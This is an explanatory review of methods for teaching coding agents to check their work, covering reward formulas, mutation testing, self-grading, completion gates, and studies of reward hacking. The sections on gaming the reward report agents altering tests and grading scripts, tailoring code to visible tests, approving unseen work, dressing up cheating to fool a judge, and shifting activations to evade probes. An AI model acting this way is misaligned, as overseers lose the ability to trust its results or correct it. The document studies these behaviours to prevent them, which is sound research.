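Deng and colleagues changed the reward so that a model claiming a solution fails must support the claim with a short program that generates an input on which the solution fails.

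| What the model achieves on a wrong solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Calls the solution wrong | 0.05 |
| Supplies an input generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Generates a legal input | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the solution | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Calling every solution wrong without evidence now earns an average of about 0.04 instead of 0.85. Correctly accepting a solution still earns 1.00 without evidence, because no single input can prove that a program is right. Accepting everything would therefore earn an average of 0.15 on this training set. It would earn 0.80 if 80% of the solutions were right, as they might be for a strong agent on ordinary work, so a team using this reward should include plenty of wrong solutions in the training tasks.

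With the new reward, the model found a breaking input for 62.7% of the wrong solutions, up from 40.6% before training. On a benchmark in which one-third of the solutions were correct, its verdicts were right 87.4% of the time, up from 71.4%.

Penalizing the model for accepting wrong solutions also made it reject more correct ones. On the harder part of that benchmark, a penalty of 0.5 raised the share of accepted solutions that were correct from 77.8% to 81.0%, but it lowered the share of correct solutions that the model accepted from 76.7% to 62.9%. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final model. An agent trained with the same penalty to judge its own work might falsely declare completion slightly less often but try to repair working code much more often. Their model judged programs written by other models and by people, so the study does not show how well it would detect its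 own mistakes.

### Testing against mutants and failed patches

Mohsin and colleagues reward an agent both for rejecting wrong programs and for judging its own patch. For each issue, the model makes six attempts, and each attempt produces a patch and a test. The training system then assembles a set S of known negatives, which are programs that a good test should reject. Some are mutants of the attempt's own patch, made by fixed rules and by Claude Opus 4.8. The rest are sibling patches, meaning the patches from the other five attempts. Only programs that fail the grading tests enter the set. The total reward for an attempt is

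R = 3.0 × correct + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

Here "correct" is 1 if the patch passes the grading tests and 0 otherwise. The edit and process terms lie between 0 and 1 and are the conditional payments for where the agent edits and whether it reproduces the bug first. The verification term is

verification = (negatives caught ÷ size of S) + 0.5 if the test catches all of them + h

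The last term, h, is based on the test's result on the agent's own patch. It is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch (false acceptance), −0.25 if the test rejects a correct one (false rejection), and 0 if the test agrees with the grader.

Suppose there are four negatives and h is 0. A test that catches three earns 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and a test that catches all four earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The first three add 0.25 each and the last adds 0.75, so the agent has a strong reason to keep looking for the one it missed. The agent has up to three revision rounds in which it can see the mutants that survived and improve its test or patch. It never sees the grading tests or their results.

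With the stated weights, a correct patch always earns more than a wrong one. The verification term ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, but a correct patch can lose at most 0.25 for false rejection, so it earns at least 3.0 − 0.25 = 2.75. A wrong patch earns at most 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1, so the agent can never gain by giving up on the fix to write a better test.

The table shows what changes for the five attempts at the date bug if the German test catches three of four negatives and the string test catches none. Attempt C gets no verification credit because it ran no test. The table leaves out the edit and process terms and compares these five attempts only with one another.

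| Attempt | Patch | Test | Reward | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | German date | 3.75 | +0.82 | +1.09 |
| B | Right | String | 3.00 | +0.82 | +0.62 |
| C | Right | None | 3.00 | +0.82 | +0.62 |
| D | Wrong | German date, fails | 0.75 | −1.22 | −0.78 |
| E | Wrong | String, passes | −0.50 | −1.22 | −1.56 |

Training now favours A over B and penalises D much less than E. But it still makes D's good test less likely, because D did worse than the average attempt. It also still makes C's false claim to have run a test more likely, because the reward doesn't depend on the final report.

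### Credit for each assertion

The training described so far gives every word in an attempt the same advantage, including assertions that contributed nothing. Mohsin and colleagues add a bonus for the assertions that catch mutants. Each caught mutant is worth one unit, adjusted for the type of fault and split equally among the assertions that caught it.

In the earlier kill matrix for the date routine, all three assertions caught one mutant, the German and English assertions both caught a second, and only the German assertion caught a third. If the types of fault carry equal weight, the credit is:

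| Assertion | Credit | Share of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Output is a string | 1/3 | 11% |
| German date | 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.83 | 61% |
| English date | 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 | 28% |

In Ockhamareto, Huang and colleagues instead credit each mutant to the first test that kills it. With the tests in the order shown, the string test would get credit for one mutant, the German test for two and the English test for none. Sharing the credit makes the result independent of the order.

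An attempt gets the assertion bonus only if it does better than the group's average and either solves the issue or catches every negative. To test whether it matters which assertions get the bonus, Mohsin and colleagues also trained a version that distributed the same total bonus at random among the assertions. That version solved 40.0% of the held-out issues on the first attempt, compared with 43.0% when the bonus went to the assertions that had earned it.

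The bonus also has a loophole: an assertion keeps its full bonus even if it rejects correct patches. The only penalty is h, which applies to the whole attempt. In a further experiment, an assertion also lost credit when it rejected a correct patch that differed from the agent's own. The agent's tests then accepted 84% of such patches, up from 78%, and the agent solved no fewer issues. That version looks better, but the main results do not use it.

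### How much the verification reward added

Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on weighted examples of its own earlier attempts, then used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for comparing several rewards. They trained on 230 SWE-bench Verified issues and tested on the other 270. Verifier precision is the share of correct patches among those that pass the agent's test.

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Verifier precision |
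|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Then trained on correctness only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Then trained on correctness and verification | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with credit per assertion | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Reinforcement learning with the full reward solved 21 more of the 270 issues than supervised fine-tuning alone. Rewarding correctness alone accounts for 12 of those, which leaves nine for the verification reward and assertion credit together. That difference is small enough that chance could explain a good part of it.

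The effect on the tests is much clearer. The median test went from no assertions to 11 and became nine lines shorter. Mohsin and colleagues also ran each model's tests on the same fixed collection of patches, so an easier set of patches cannot explain the improvement.

| Model | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 30% | 2.3 |
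| After supervised fine-tuning | 72% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Then trained on correctness only | 74% | 22% | 3.4 |
| Then trained with the full reward | 80% | 12.6% | 6.3 |

The untrained model's factor of 2.3 is the same as the average for the first checks of the ten terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied. Precision was only 41.7% despite the improvement because few of the patches in the collection were right, about a tenth judging by these acceptance rates. If half had been right, a pass from the fully trained model's test would have been correct about 86% of the time, compared with 69% before training.

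Even when the untrained model wrote the patches, better tests from the trained model raised the share of issues solved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

The known negatives from mutation testing seem essential. When Mohsin and colleagues removed mutation testing but kept the rest of the reward, including the part for a correct patch, the model solved 38.1% of the issues, slightly fewer than with the correctness reward alone. The weighting also matters, since putting less weight on correctness raised verifier precision to 43.2% but reduced the share of issues solved to 38.9%.

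The 270 test issues were not used in training, but the researchers had used all 500 issues to diagnose the model's weaknesses and design the method, which may have made the gains look larger than they would be elsewhere. On the 90 test issues from projects absent from the training data, reinforcement learning raised the share solved from 32.2% to 40.0%, about as much as on the other 180. On SWE-bench Pro, the share solved rose from 15.7% to 20.2%, but verifier precision rose only from 21.0% to 24.7%. The model's ability to fix issues seems to have carried over to that benchmark better than its ability to test the fixes.

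### Comparing whole attempts

All of these rewards need a test that the training system can run on other programs. Much useful checking, such as reading a log or looking at a related file before editing, doesn't produce such a test. Wu and colleagues instead have the model compare whole trajectories, a method called behavioural self-rewarding.

After a group of attempts at the same issue, the grading tests divide them into passes and failures. The model being trained then acts as a judge and compares pairs of attempts with the same result. It sees the reference fix and a shortened record of each attempt, which keeps the actions and their output but leaves out the agent's reasoning. For two failures, it decides which made more useful progress. For two passes, it considers whether the agent worked efficiently, made a focused fix and verified the result. It also rates each preference as slight,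 clear or strong. A statistical model for paired comparisons turns these preferences into a score q between −1 and 1, and the reward becomes

R = 1 + a₁ × q for an attempt that passes

R = a₀ × q for an attempt that fails

As long as a₀ + a₁ is less than 1, every pass earns more than every failure. In the main experiments, a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0. The bonus could therefore distinguish between the failed attempts D and E, but not among A, B and C. It could also provide a training signal when all attempts failed. The instruction to consider whether the agent had verified the result appeared only in the comparison of passes, and that comparison did not affect the reward in these experiments.

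Wu and colleagues chose these values because ranking the passes as well gave no further improvement. After 270 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model solved an average of 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues, up from 31.0% with the outcome reward alone. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the content of the comparisons mattered. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 35.5%, which is within the variation between evaluation runs.

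Little of the gain came from checking. The paper's measure of testing after an edit rose only from 0.301 to 0.311, and the study did not measure whether the tests could have exposed an error. The evidence therefore supports behavioural self-rewarding more as a way to learn from failed attempts than as a way to teach verification. The method also depends on the model's own judgement, so the model can learn to earn high grades without improving its work.

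## Keeping agents from gaming the reward

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. The agent doesn't have to intend to cheat, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior preceded a high reward. A better reward formula closes some loopholes, such as rewarding the agent for running any test. Other loopholes appear only during training, because the agent keeps changing while the check stays the same.

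### Tests that agree with the code

A model that writes both a program and its tests can succeed at both by writing tests that the program already passes. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) calls this self-collusion. Penalizing weak tests may not prevent it, because the same model is also rewarded when its code passes. Hiding the program from the test writer prevents it, but the tests then become generic and miss faults specific to that program.

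Code-A1 instead trains two models with opposed rewards. The coder's reward rises when its program passes more tests, and the tester's rises when the program fails. Half of the tester's reward depends on whether its tests are valid, so that it can't succeed by writing impossible ones. The system checks validity by running the tests on a reference solution. The resulting coders, with up to 7 billion parameters, matched or beat coders trained on human-written tests. This setup protects the reward during training, but an agent in ordinary use will still write tests for its own code.

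*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) uses a single model but scores its tests against ground-truth tests written by others. The reward for each test is the mutual information between its results and the programs' true correctness, which measures how much knowing whether a program passes reduces uncertainty about whether it is right. With two right programs and two wrong ones, a test that passes only the right ones gets one bit, the maximum here, and a test that passes all four gets nothing. A test that passes only the wrong ones is as informative as the first, but it also gets nothing because its results are reversed.

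### When the author is also the grader

The danger is greater when a model relies on its own opinion to grade its work. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model follow written instructions and then answer yes or no to each item on a checklist of requirements, with more reward for more yes answers. Over 400 training steps, the measured reward rose while the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. They call this always-yes collapse because the grader comes to approve almost everything.

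A small calculation shows how it happens. Let c be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers the grader approves, and m the share of wrong answers it approves:

expected reward = c·a + (1 − c)·m

If 40% of the model's answers are right (c = 0.4), and the grader approves 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (m = 0.3), the average reward is 0.54. It rises to 0.60 if the model improves until half its answers are right. It also rises to 0.60 if the answers stay the same but the grader approves 40% of the wrong ones. Using a separate grader with fixed weights prevents this loosening. When the same weights write and grade the answers, a single update can change both, and the reward does not distinguish better work from looser grading. Once the grader approves everything, all attempts earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

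Dash and colleagues also point to shared blind spots, since the answers a model produces most readily may be the ones it is most overconfident about. But one of their comparisons suggests that the shared update caused most of the harm. When a frozen copy of the original model did the grading, the score was practically unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%.

Their remedies work on the grader:

- **Labelled examples** train the model to grade answers whose correctness is already known.
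- **Replayed examples** do the same with the model's recent answers, using its own repeated votes as labels and leaving out items on which the votes were too divided.
- **Repeated votes** on each item make the reward less noisy.
- **A penalty on yes votes** applies only to answers that failed at least one item, so it does not discourage approval of answers that met every requirement.

| Training | IFEval after 100 steps |
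|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, three votes | 76.3% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, eight votes | 77.0% |

These runs lasted 100 steps and the collapse happened over 400, so it is unclear how long the remedies hold. The gains are also much smaller than those from using GPT-OSS-20B as a separate grader, which brought the score to 82.4% after 200 steps. A team that has a stronger grader or tests it can run should use them, and keep self-grading for tasks they can't check.

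### Approving work unseen

Accurate feedback can also teach an agent to skip the check. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work. The agents could approve work only after receiving the complete log, which was too long to send, so the rule required them to reject it. But the work was correct about 87% of the time, and each time an agent rejected correct work, it learned that its verdict had been wrong. Within ten rounds, the agents were approving work they had not seen. Both agents in a pair did so in 65.0% of rounds.

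An extra penalty for approving bad work helps less as the work gets better. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection costs 1 and a wrong approval costs 1 + λ. If p is the chance that the work is right, approving it unseen pays whenever

p > (2 + λ) / (4 + λ)

For rejection to be the better choice, λ has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95. A coding agent that judges its own patches has the same incentive to accept them, because the more often its code is right, the less it loses by skipping the test.

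Luo and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on whether the agent has received the log. An agent with the log earns 1 for a correct verdict and -1 for a wrong one. An agent without it earns 0 for rejecting the work and -1 for approving it, whether or not the work was right. After training, joint approval without the log fell to 1.0% of rounds, with no detectable loss in performance on the agents' own tasks. The agents still approved work when the log arrived, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. However, the system confirms only that the log arrived, so an agent could still approve work without reading the log carefully.

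### What agents did in Qwen's training runs

*The Verification Horizon* reports how often a Qwen model took shortcuts on its training tasks when the reward came from real tests. The Qwen team had already removed later commits from the repositories' histories and cut off network access wherever a task did not need it.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests | Correlation with passing |
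|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% | |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | −0.04 |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% | −0.05 |
| Altering the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% | −0.11 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | −0.11 |
| Tailoring the patch to the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% | −0.02 |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | +0.05 |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | +0.01 |

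The team concludes that cleaning up the environment removed much of the advantage of the first five behaviours, while retrieving the solution still gave an advantage. The first conclusion is less certain than the second, because agents may resort to altering tests when a task is hard, and their pass rate would then be low even if the shortcut helped. Training depends on how a shortcut compares with other attempts at the same task, which figures pooled over all tasks cannot show. Even the shortcuts that looked unpromising earned rewards, and about 15% of all attempts fitted the code to visible tests and passed.

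The team then added a monitor that checks each trajectory's commands, network access, Git operations and edits for known shortcuts, such as opening the original pull request. A match lowers the reward. Because the team believes no fixed checker stays adequate, a reviewing agent reads a sample of trajectories after each stretch of training, mainly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any new shortcuts to the list.

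| Average over three SWE-bench variants | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly eight points, so a team looking only at test results would have thought the monitor made the model worse. The Qwen team credits the improvement to the monitor together with a judge of task quality, but the comparison varies only the monitor. The monitor is also used to determine which solutions count as hacked, so any shortcut it missed would be counted as a clean pass. If monitoring taught the model to use such shortcuts, the 20-point rise overstates the gain in honest solutions.

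### Removing tasks that reward guessing

Tests also encourage gaming when they check for details the instruction leaves out, because an agent that finds the original fix passes them every time. The Qwen team therefore uses its quality judge to filter tasks before training, keeping those with a clear instruction and tests that match it. The team runs the judge several times on each task and decides by vote.

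With worked examples and the reference fix, the judge's F1 score for recognising whether tests match the instruction rose from 75% to 81%. Its score on clarity fell from 94% to 91%, perhaps because an instruction seems clearer to a reader who knows the answer.

Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. The filter removes one incentive to cheat, but it does not stop an agent from taking shortcuts on a sound task.

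### Checks for a judge to see

When a model judges the trajectory, an agent can earn reward by looking careful. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where a solution could cheat by replacing the function that ran its tests. A language model judge penalised solutions it suspected of cheating. Among the solutions that cheated, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly more likely to miss cheating in solutions with these additions.

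Models can also game the reward by writing longer output. When the Qwen team scored web pages from screenshots and source code, models learned to write ever longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser gave better results, and the code did not keep growing.

Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that exploit no loophole. They guess in their reasoning which tests the grader will run, write a couple of easy ones and stop as soon as those pass. A monitor that checks for altered tests would not flag this. Fu's account comes from practice and gives no rates, but it matches the weak assertions that other studies have measured. Catching this behaviour requires testing the agent's own tests, for example by running them on the buggy code.

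### Honest work or better concealment?

OpenAI found in 2025 that Codex became far more likely to admit that a task was impossible after training that penalised reports contradicting its actions. But Baker and colleagues found in the same year that penalising signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning could leave the cheating in place and make the reasoning less revealing.

Wong and colleagues add evidence of concealment. They monitored training with either judges or probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When either was applied in the straightforward way, most training runs still ended in cheating. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to whether it would prevent cheating. An artificial monitor that was given the correct answers, but had 30% of them flipped at random, did at least as well as the real ones because random errors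 leave no pattern to exploit.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *HACKTRACE*. They also penalised cheating detected from internal activations, in an 8-billion-parameter model whose prompt encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. A strong penalty reduced the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%, and raised honest passes from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. However, about half of those honest solutions were still wrong, as they failed hidden tests.

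The penalty's effect depended on the evidence used to set it. When a simple classifier based on the words in the code set the penalty, the model learned to cheat without leaving comments in the code. The classifier then missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating returned to 46% of passes. An activation monitor not used in that training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues built their monitor from labelled attempts by the same model in the same setting, whereas the probes that failed for Wong and colleagues were built from other data. A probe that Wong and colleagues built from their own environment also suppressed cheating. In new runs, however, the model's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, so the model was learning to evade the probe even while it behaved well. Jiang and colleagues also trained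 on far fewer attempts, 960 in each main run compared with about 102,000 for Wong and colleagues, so their model had much less opportunity to find a way around the monitor.

The size of the penalty matters as well. Jiang and colleagues subtract λ times a suspicion score between 0 and 1 from a reward of 1 for passing. At λ = 0.5, a passing cheat with a suspicion score of 1 still receives 0.5, more than an honest failure. In that setting, 81% of passing attempts involved cheating. At λ = 2, the same cheat receives −1, and the share of passing attempts that involved cheating fell to 2–3%. But Wong and colleagues found that stronger signals from the monitor also encouraged evasion. In their most forceful setup, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers that mainly served to lower the monitor's score. Dropping suspicious attempts from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift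 in activations but not all of the cheating.

An agent's good behaviour may also depend on being monitored. OpenAI describes a model that was instructed not to use code. The model considered using it anyway, but decided to comply after reasoning that someone inspecting the conversation would see the code.

Monitoring during training seems worth doing, especially if it covers the agent's actions rather than its descriptions of them. But it reliably reduces only the shortcuts the monitor can detect. To find out whether the rest of the agent's behaviour is honest, a team needs evidence that never influenced the reward, and a second judge may not be independent enough. In the runs by Wong and colleagues, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30–34% for three judges the model had never faced.

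### A short audit

A team can repeat the following checks at intervals during training.

1. **Grade a sample with tests that never affect the reward.** *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes this arrangement, with a leaky grader for training and a strict one only for auditing. If the training score rises and the strict score does not, the agent is probably exploiting the difference. Long tasks deserve the most attention. When Zhao and colleagues compared visible and hidden test results, the gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.
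2. **Restore the test files and grading scripts, then run everything again in a clean container.** A pass that disappears depended on something the agent changed, though the change may have been innocent.
3. **Try kinds of fault that training did not include.** The agent trained by Mohsin and colleagues, for example, rejected a smaller share of genuine wrong patches than of familiar mutants.
4. **Read the trajectories with the highest rewards, and record attempted shortcuts as well as successful ones.** Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on successful cheating often ranked failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work.
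5. **Compare how often the agent checks with how often its checks expose wrong work.** Use the same set of wrong patches each time. If the agent runs more checks but still catches 60% of those patches, it has learned to check more often without learning to check better.

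## Teaching by demonstration, prompt and completion gate

A model can game a reward for checking its work, and computing that reward takes many attempts at every task. A team can instead show the model examples of good checking or ask for checking in the prompt. The team can also add a completion gate, a step outside the agent that must accept the work before the run can end.

### Demonstrations on the student's own mistakes

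The simplest demonstration is a recording of a stronger model, the teacher, solving a task. Training makes a weaker model, the student, more likely to write everything the teacher wrote, so the student sees only checks of the teacher's work. For example, the teacher might fix a date routine for every locale on its first attempt, so its checks pass and it stops. The student, working alone, might fix only German dates, and it would have seen no example of finding and fixing that mistake.

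Luo and colleagues, who had diagnosed ten terminal agents, designed Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD) to close this gap. It has five steps.

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over with the same history and the same files. A temporary instruction asks it to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again.
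3. The official grader scores the final state, and only runs that pass enter the training set.
4. The training team deletes the temporary instruction from the record, because the student will not have it in use.
5. Training covers only the teacher's part. The student's part remains as context.

The loss is

L(θ) = −E [ Σ log π_θ(a_t | x, τ_<t) ], summed over t = t_c, …, T − 1

Here x is the task, t_c is the step at which the candidate is complete, T is the end of the run, a_t is the teacher's action at step t, and τ_<t is everything before it, including the student's work. Minimising L makes the model π_θ more likely to do what the teacher did from t_c on. L has no terms for the steps before t_c, so the student doesn't learn to repeat its own mistakes. The training set also includes runs with a correct candidate, since they show when to stop.

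The temporary instruction is long and strict. Only command output produced after the last relevant edit counts as evidence, and the teacher may not derive an expected value from the code under test. When a check fails, the teacher must decide whether the work or the check is wrong. But Step 3 tests only the result, so a run in which the teacher barely checked a correct candidate, using something like the string test, would also enter the set.

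### What the demonstrations achieved

Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models with GLM-5.2 as the teacher, using about 7,500 examples for each model. The comparison with whole-trajectory copying used the same tasks.

| Student | TerminalBench 2.1: untrained | Whole trajectory | SCVD | SWE-bench Verified: untrained | Whole trajectory | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
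| 27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| 35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On TerminalBench 2.1, SCVD scored 9.74 to 16.85 points higher than the untrained models and 4.49 to 8.61 points higher than copying whole trajectories. The SWE-bench results may matter more to a team that plans to use its model outside the training setup, because those runs used the OpenHands scaffold, while the training runs came from Terminus-2. On SWE-bench, copying whole trajectories lowered the 9B model's score by almost 26 points, while SCVD lowered it by about two and raised the scores of the two larger models. The tasks changed along with the scaffold, so the drop can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

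Luo and colleagues tested whether the student's own mistakes matter by varying who wrote the first part of each run for the 9B model. The model scored 33.3% when it wrote that part itself, 31.5% and 31.8% when one of the two larger Qwen models did, and 29.2% when the teacher did. The three Qwen figures are too close to rank, given how much the runs varied. The gap between them and the teacher's figure is more convincing, although it rests on three evaluation runs of 89 tasks.

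Better checking explains only part of the improvement. Averaged over the three models, SCVD gained 12.7 points, of which 7.2 came from work after the first candidate and 5.5 from better first candidates. Its advantage over whole-trajectory copying was about 7 points, of which about 3 came from work after the first candidate and 4 from work before it, though SCVD never trains on the earlier stage. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to verify may also improve earlier decisions. Another possibility is that copying the teacher throughout disturbed working habits that suited the student, which would fit the losses on SWE-bench. The paper does not report error detection and repair separately after training, so it is unclear which of the two improved.

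On tasks that all versions could solve, SCVD cut the number of turns by 12 to 36% and total tokens by up to 22%. But the models generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as many output tokens, and providers usually charge several times more for output than for input, so the total cost may rise.

### Demonstrating when to stop

Demonstrations can come from the agent's own runs instead of a stronger model. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to follow their rule of stopping once the tests have passed twice on the same patch. They cut the agent's runs at that point, added a submission, and mixed these 215 examples with 896 in which the agent continued as before. On 256 other tasks, the trained agent cost 30% less to run and its solve rate was 1.2 percentage points lower, averaged over six training runs. The change in solve rate across those runs ranged from a 3.1-point drop to a 1.2-point gain.

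Where the demonstrations stopped mattered a lot. With submissions placed at random earlier commands, the agent learned to give up and solved 2.2% of issues. Labels taken from the hidden tests also failed, because nothing the agent had seen by then distinguished a correct patch from a wrong one. A demonstration can teach a decision only if the agent has the evidence for it. The agent also inherits the faults of the rule used to choose the stopping point. In SWE-agent, where stopping early loses some repairs, the trained agent's solve rate was 3.2 percentage points lower.

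Prompting for the same behaviour achieved much less. When Yang and colleagues replaced the prompt's last step with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by 8.4%.

### Naming a technique in the prompt

The most detailed evidence on prompts for testing comes from programmer Dan Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust from the written specification, without internet access or sight of the tests. Luu tested 26 prompt conditions, from "Use test-driven development" to "Make no mistakes", running each 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at very high effort. The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

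No instruction did much better than the rest, and the prompt with no testing instruction scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, but those runs looked no different from the ones without it. Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking, and the records of what the agents did are more useful.

| Instruction | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Wrote twice as many tests, but often missed the hard cases |
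| Differential testing (compare two implementations) | Usually wrote the same thing twice, with the same bug in both |
| Fuzzing | Mostly sent random bytes that the program rejects at once |
| Verus (a proof tool) | Proved simple facts, some of them only that an assumption implies itself |
| Audit the code afterwards | Changed something in 151 of 160 runs, but often repeated the original mistake |

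Zstd can split data into four streams, for example, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, which can't expose a mix-up in their order. The techniques themselves seem sound, but the agents rarely used them effectively. Only 10 fuzzing runs out of 160 generated structured random inputs, and the agents found real bugs in half of those. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an account of a much smaller trial, mentions a similar problem. Agents asked to write tests first often wrote the code first or never confirmed that the new test failed.

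Longer instructions weren't reliably better. Luu also tried four skills, files of guidance that an agent can open when needed. The one for Hegel, a testing library, raised the cost by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort without improving correctness. The agents opened another skill in only 108 of 160 runs.

Luu's own short skill scored highest. It asked the agent to list likely mistakes before coding and to devise a check for each one that would give different results for the right and wrong readings. That is close to a definition of a substantive check, but agents still sometimes wrote checks that couldn't detect the mistake. One correctly identified reversed bit order as a risk, then tested for it with an input that is the same in both directions.

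This result comes from one model on one main task, although 40 runs per condition on a specification for the email protocol IMAP gave similar results. Luu also reports from experience that several prompts that worked with GPT-5.5 became unreliable with GPT-5.6. Prompts therefore need retesting when the model changes.

### How a completion gate works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users install a gate called a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent finishes responding. The agent may stop if the script exits with code 0, but has to continue if it exits with code 2, in which case the model receives the script's error message. For the date routine, the script could run a German and a Japanese test and, if the Japanese one fails, return "Japanese date is still in English".

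The hook can also call a model. A prompt hook makes one call to judge the information it is given, with a default limit of 30 seconds. An agent hook can read files and run commands for up to 50 turns, with a default limit of 60 seconds. *StateM (2026)*, a control system for Codex and Claude Code, uses a stop hook to return unfinished items on a written plan to the agent, but lets the agent stop if it is explicitly blocked by something external.

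A gate can wrongly keep an agent running when the agent cannot satisfy it. Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks with no tool call in between, and ends the turn with a warning. An agent that keeps running commands can continue for longer, so *StateM* recommends limits on retries, time and resources. A prompt hook can also mark a condition as impossible, which lets the agent stop. When a run ends in any of these ways, the work has not passed the gate, and the user should treat it as unverified.

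A broken gate may instead let the agent stop as if the check had passed. By default, this happens when a hook crashes with some other exit code. Setting the hook to block on failure prevents it.

Wrong approvals are harder to notice. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes gates that pass when the thing they should check is missing, so an agent can satisfy them by deleting the file. One gate for catching invented legal citations built its search pattern from the list of genuine ones. An invented case in an unfamiliar format didn't match the pattern, so the gate never examined it. The authors found that 47 of their own gates could pass this way, all of which had already shipped and passed review. Other checks took the expected value from the work under test.

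After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results. But those same results had guided the repairs, and the gates accepted 23.3% of results damaged in a new way. Like any other check, a gate therefore needs testing with faults that its author did not use to build it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping the fixed check, adding a model reviewer, and requiring both to accept. If the tests accept 30% of wrong patches and the reviewer accepts half of those, 15% of wrong patches get through. Even a poor reviewer can't raise that share above 30%, but it can reject correct patches. If the tests accept 90% of correct patches and the reviewer accepts 90% of those, 81% of correct patches pass both.

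### A second look by the agent or by someone else

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 arrangements of prompts, gates and reviewers with seven coding models, using about 30 selected tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. They compared accuracy and cost with those of the same agent without these additions.

| Arrangement | Terminal-Bench, points | SWE-bench, points | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
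|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Gate that asks for a recheck, with time reserved | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13× | 1.20× |
| Gate that always rejects the first attempt to finish | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate reviewer | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

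These are averages over the seven models, and individual results varied widely. The initial instruction was to run the result the way a user would and read the output, rather than to use a named technique, which may be why it did a little better than most of Luu's prompts.

The always-rejecting gate had no information about the work. It sent a message that an automated verification had found the task incomplete. Depending on the model, agents then worked for a median of 12 to 19 more steps and changed files in 86 to 96% of the runs on Terminal-Bench. This helped on average, probably because the agents had initially gotten only about 55% of those tasks right, so there were many errors to fix. An agent that is usually right would have more correct work to break. Checking can also do damage. In one run, Kimi-K2.7-Code responded to a request to recheck by pushing test content to the branches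 it was supposed to deliver, left it there, and failed.

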